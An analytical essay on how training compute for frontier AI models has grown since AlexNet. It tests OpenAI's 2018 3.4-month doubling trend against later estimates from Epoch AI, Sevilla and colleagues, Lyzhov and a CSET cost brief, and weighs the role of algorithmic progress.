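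Algorithmic progress seems to have contributed less than compute in the years that OpenAI charted. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled fewer than four times over the 61 months of OpenAI's trend, while compute doubled about 18 times. The AlexNet benchmark probably understates progress at the frontier, but the difference is large. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithms and compute now contribute about equally.

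Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that this total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, the initial training on text. One commenter replied that the largest models could have used more, because the statement covers only most of the models. Still, Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so some newer frontier models needed less than a fifth as much.

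Figures from OpenAI also suggest a weaker link between pretraining loss and capability. In November 2026 the company published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a small sample of its own code. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining has since become important again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The faster fall could come from better data or algorithms as well as from larger training runs.

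Garfinkel was right that the returns to compute alone were modest. With k at 0.168, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better algorithms would have taken about 500 times as much compute. But the disappointing slowdown he forecast did not happen. Compute has grown more slowly since 2018, yet Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose about twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. Garfinkel had assumed that compute would remain a main driver of progress and that little else would change, but algorithms improved faster than he assumed.

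Crox did better on this point. Training runs passed both brain milestones by 2025, and much of the progress since then has come from algorithms, though this does not show that the brain sets a threshold. The evidence is also consistent with Gwern's hypothesis, which concerns whether scale is enough, because better algorithms can make the same scale cheaper.

The size of a single training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do, at least when comparing models from different years or developers. But a developer's total compute may matter as much as ever, because researchers find better algorithms largely by training models to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. OpenAI's 2018 method counted only the compute used to train individual models, so its trend would not change if a developer doubled its computing power and used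 all of the increase for small experiments.

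## How the extrapolation compares with what happened

OpenAI's trend began with AlexNet in September 2012. The table extends it from there at one doubling every 3.4 months and compares it with the largest known training run at each date.

| Date | Line from AlexNet (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Line divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 1.3 × 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero, 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.8 |
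| May 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | GPT-3, 3 × 10^23 | About 200 |
| March 2023 | 7 × 10^28 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | About 3,500 |
| December 2026 | 7 × 10^32 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | About 1.4 million |

AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and May 2020 came 92 months later:

92 / 3.4 ≈ 27.1 doublings

5 × 10^17 × 2^27.1 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Compute would double ten times in the next 34 months, to March 2023, growing about 1,000-fold. It would double another 13.2 times in the 45 months from then to December 2026, growing by a further factor of nearly 10,000.

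Grok 4 dates from July 2025, but Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in 2026. No existing machine could come close to the extrapolation's last figure, 7 × 10^32 operations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At a third of that speed, the data centre would need more than 40,000 years to reach that total.

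Compute still grew about a billionfold from AlexNet to Grok 4. That is 30 doublings in 154 months, or roughly one every five months. Extending the 3.4-month trend to July 2025 gives a figure about 40,000 times too high.

### The stall after 2018

The trend broke down almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (April 2021) added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lyzhov estimated that Google's chatbot Meena had used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had used less than a thousandth as much.

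Lyzhov wrote that staying on the trend would take a run "around 100 times" the size of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That multiple was too low. GPT-3 was already about 200-fold below the trend line from AlexNet when it came out in May 2020, and about 2,000-fold below it when Lyzhov's post appeared eleven months later. Lyzhov put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million to $12 million, so a run 2,000 times as large would have cost $10 billion to $24 billion, which is around the $20 billion ceiling that Carey had set for a company.

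Commenters questioned the estimate for AlphaStar. An earlier calculation had put its training at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. It assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each, using 16 TPUs per agent. Lyzhov thought this misread DeepMind's blog post, because the 14 days covered the whole league, which new agents joined over time while older ones stayed on only as fixed opponents. Lyzhov used the figures in DeepMind's later *Nature* paper (12 agents, 44 days and 32 TPUs per agent) and got 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Another commenter pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold several of them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22.

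These estimates differ by a factor of 40, which shows how little outsiders could sometimes tell from published descriptions. But the trend could have continued only if the highest estimate had been right, and the final correction made the stall look slightly worse.

One commenter relayed Gwern's suggestion that disruptions to supply and demand had partly caused the stall, in which case it might be temporary. Another doubted that companies would pay for much larger models until the models could earn back their cost.

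### Why the 2018 rate did not last

Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, far slower than OpenAI's estimate of every 3.4 months. For the period OpenAI studied, their figure was close to OpenAI's, so most of the difference comes from slower growth afterwards rather than from an error in OpenAI's measurement.

Sevilla and colleagues also separated "large-scale" models, which used far more compute than other systems of their time. The table gives the doubling times before and after AlphaZero came out, with 95% confidence intervals.

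| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 months (3.1 to 6.0) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months (2.1 to 3.5), from September 2015 | 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6) |

They offer two interpretations. There may have been a single trend, which slowed after 2017 from doubling every four months to every five. Or companies with much larger budgets may have started a separate trend of very large models in late 2015, while ordinary models kept growing at about the same rate as before. In that case, OpenAI's line started among ordinary models and ended among very large ones, so part of its slope came from the jump between the two groups.

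Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second interpretation because it fits the years after 2017 better and a sudden increase in funding would explain it. But they are not confident in it. They picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced that selection.

The single trend also doesn't fit a simple slowdown. If the doubling time had just lengthened from 3.7 months to 4.5, the figure for the whole decade should lie between the two, but it is 5.7. It can be higher because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much. A few giant systems at the end of the first period would produce such a drop, which favours the second interpretation. But they can't fully explain it, because the line for regular-scale models also drops, by about a factor of five.

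The slowdown is clear only among the largest models. Their confidence intervals for the two periods do not overlap, while those for all models overlap almost entirely. OpenAI's trend was about the largest models, so they are the relevant comparison for extrapolations of it.

With so few large models, one or two can change the result. AlphaGo Zero is near the end of OpenAI's line, where a point has the most influence on the slope. Sevilla and colleagues calculated the doubling time for systems that had set compute records since 2016, with and without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind Go program from 2017. With both programs, the doubling time was 8.5 months, with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months. (They report about a year in their text but 8.5 months in their table.) Without them, it was 7.5 months, and the remaining systems lay much closer to the fitted line.

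Epoch AI also left out both programs when it analysed data up to May 2024. They were unusual for machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them exaggerates both the growth that OpenAI reported before 2018 and the stall that followed.

The trend looked steep even without AlphaGo Zero. From AlexNet to Google's translation system of September 2016, the doubling time is 3.5 months, using OpenAI's figure of 79 petaflop/s-days. That figure includes a 32-fold multiplier for the production version, and without it the doubling time is 5.5 months.

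### The cost of staying on the line

Carey had already argued that money would end the trend within a few years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise with newer prices. They assumed that

- compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months;
- a petaflop/s-day would continue to cost about $450, the price of renting Google's TPUs;
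- the chips would always run at their maximum speed; and
- developers could get as many chips as they could pay for.

The last two assumptions make training look cheaper or easier than it is. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million, but Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more accurate. They chose low prices to avoid overstating how soon the trend would end.

On these assumptions, the largest training run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson. In October 2024 it would pass about $450 billion, equivalent to the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP. In June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States.

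Cheaper chips would hardly have delayed the point at which the cost passed GDP. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, that would happen in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which is slightly faster than the second case but still far too slow to offset a doubling of compute every 3.4 months.

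Lohn and Musser's dates are, if anything, too late. Their line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, about a fortieth of the value on the line that starts from AlexNet. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 40-fold in about 18 months, so on the higher line a training run would have cost more than US GDP by the end of 2024.

The brief was right that the trend had to break, and it says this might already have happened. But it also says the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, which its own figures contradict. It puts GPT-3 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, which is about 19 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months.

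The calculation in the CSET brief rules out only one particular growth rate. Slower exponential growth can continue much longer before it becomes unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs that started at $4.6 million for GPT-3 would pass a US GDP of about $30 trillion around the end of 2032. This growth will have to slow too, but it has already continued past the dates in the brief.

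### Growth since 2018

Epoch AI found that compute for frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest when they came out, grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, doubling about every six months. The 90% confidence interval is 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold, and including the two AlphaGo programs lowers the estimate to 3.3-fold. The slowdown could have happened anytime from late 2016 to mid-2019.

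Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that researchers before 2018 had a "compute overhang". Their experiments used little of the computing power already available, so once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get. This fits OpenAI's account of researchers moving from one or two GPUs to hundreds.

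Language models later followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, doubling every 3.7 months. They grew this fast mostly because they had started small. Around mid-2020 the largest ones caught up with the biggest AI systems of any kind, and their growth slowed to about fivefold a year. A very short doubling time may therefore be typical of a method that has just become popular and can still draw on a lot of unused compute and money.

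Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a large model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. Growth did not return to the 2018 rate when the shortage ended, so the shortage can't be the main cause. The difficulty of building and running big clusters is close to Epoch AI's explanation.

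Growth of four- to fivefold a year has predicted later models much better than OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. Starting from GPT-3, the slower rates give 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, they give 4 to 8 × 10^25, against an estimate of 5 × 10^25. OpenAI's rate gives 3 × 10^26 for GPT-4, 15 times Epoch's estimate, even when the calculation starts from GPT-3 instead of AlexNet.

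This comparison favors the slower rates because Epoch AI used GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to estimate them. Epoch AI therefore repeated the exercise using only models released before GPT-3, and found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating these rates to March 2023 gives between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a wide range that includes GPT-4's training compute. A forecaster in 2020 could have come reasonably close by using more systems and a longer period than OpenAI did.

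Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that training compute for leading language models was still growing fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is a doubling every 5.2 months. Across all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold a year and attributes most of the growth to higher spending. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for the evaluator METR, reports a 3.6-month doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete, not in training compute. Task length is measured by how long the tasks take skilled people.

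The estimates for recent models are less certain than those for older ones. Several developers disclose too little for a direct estimate, and Epoch AI identifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP partly by checking whether they score as well as models known to have used that much. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. If that is also true of other companies' models, recent growth has been slower than fivefold.

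The record may have stalled again. If it had kept growing fivefold a year, a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP would have followed Grok 4 by December 2026, but none is publicly known. Companies may have kept such runs secret, but Transformer reports that they have also been using a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a large run. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would leave Grok 4's record intact. He also guessed that the company's next, larger model would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

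Supply could also slow growth. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, and the record for computing capacity in one data centre is doubling every seven months. If training compute is to double every five months, training runs must therefore use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. That share can still grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. It is harder to keep lengthening runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop extending their runs and do not add more chips to compensate.

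Growth in compute slowed after 2017 but stayed faster than Moore's law, though in 2021 it would have been easy to conclude that it had fallen back to that rate. The record rose about 3,100-fold, or 11.6 doublings, from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI's trend would have given 27 doublings over the same period, and a doubling every two years would have given fewer than four. Brockman's prediction of another five years at the 2018 rate was far too high, since the record grew only about 125-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4. A forecast that compute would return to Moore's law after 2017 would have been too low by a factor of about 200 by the time of Grok 4.
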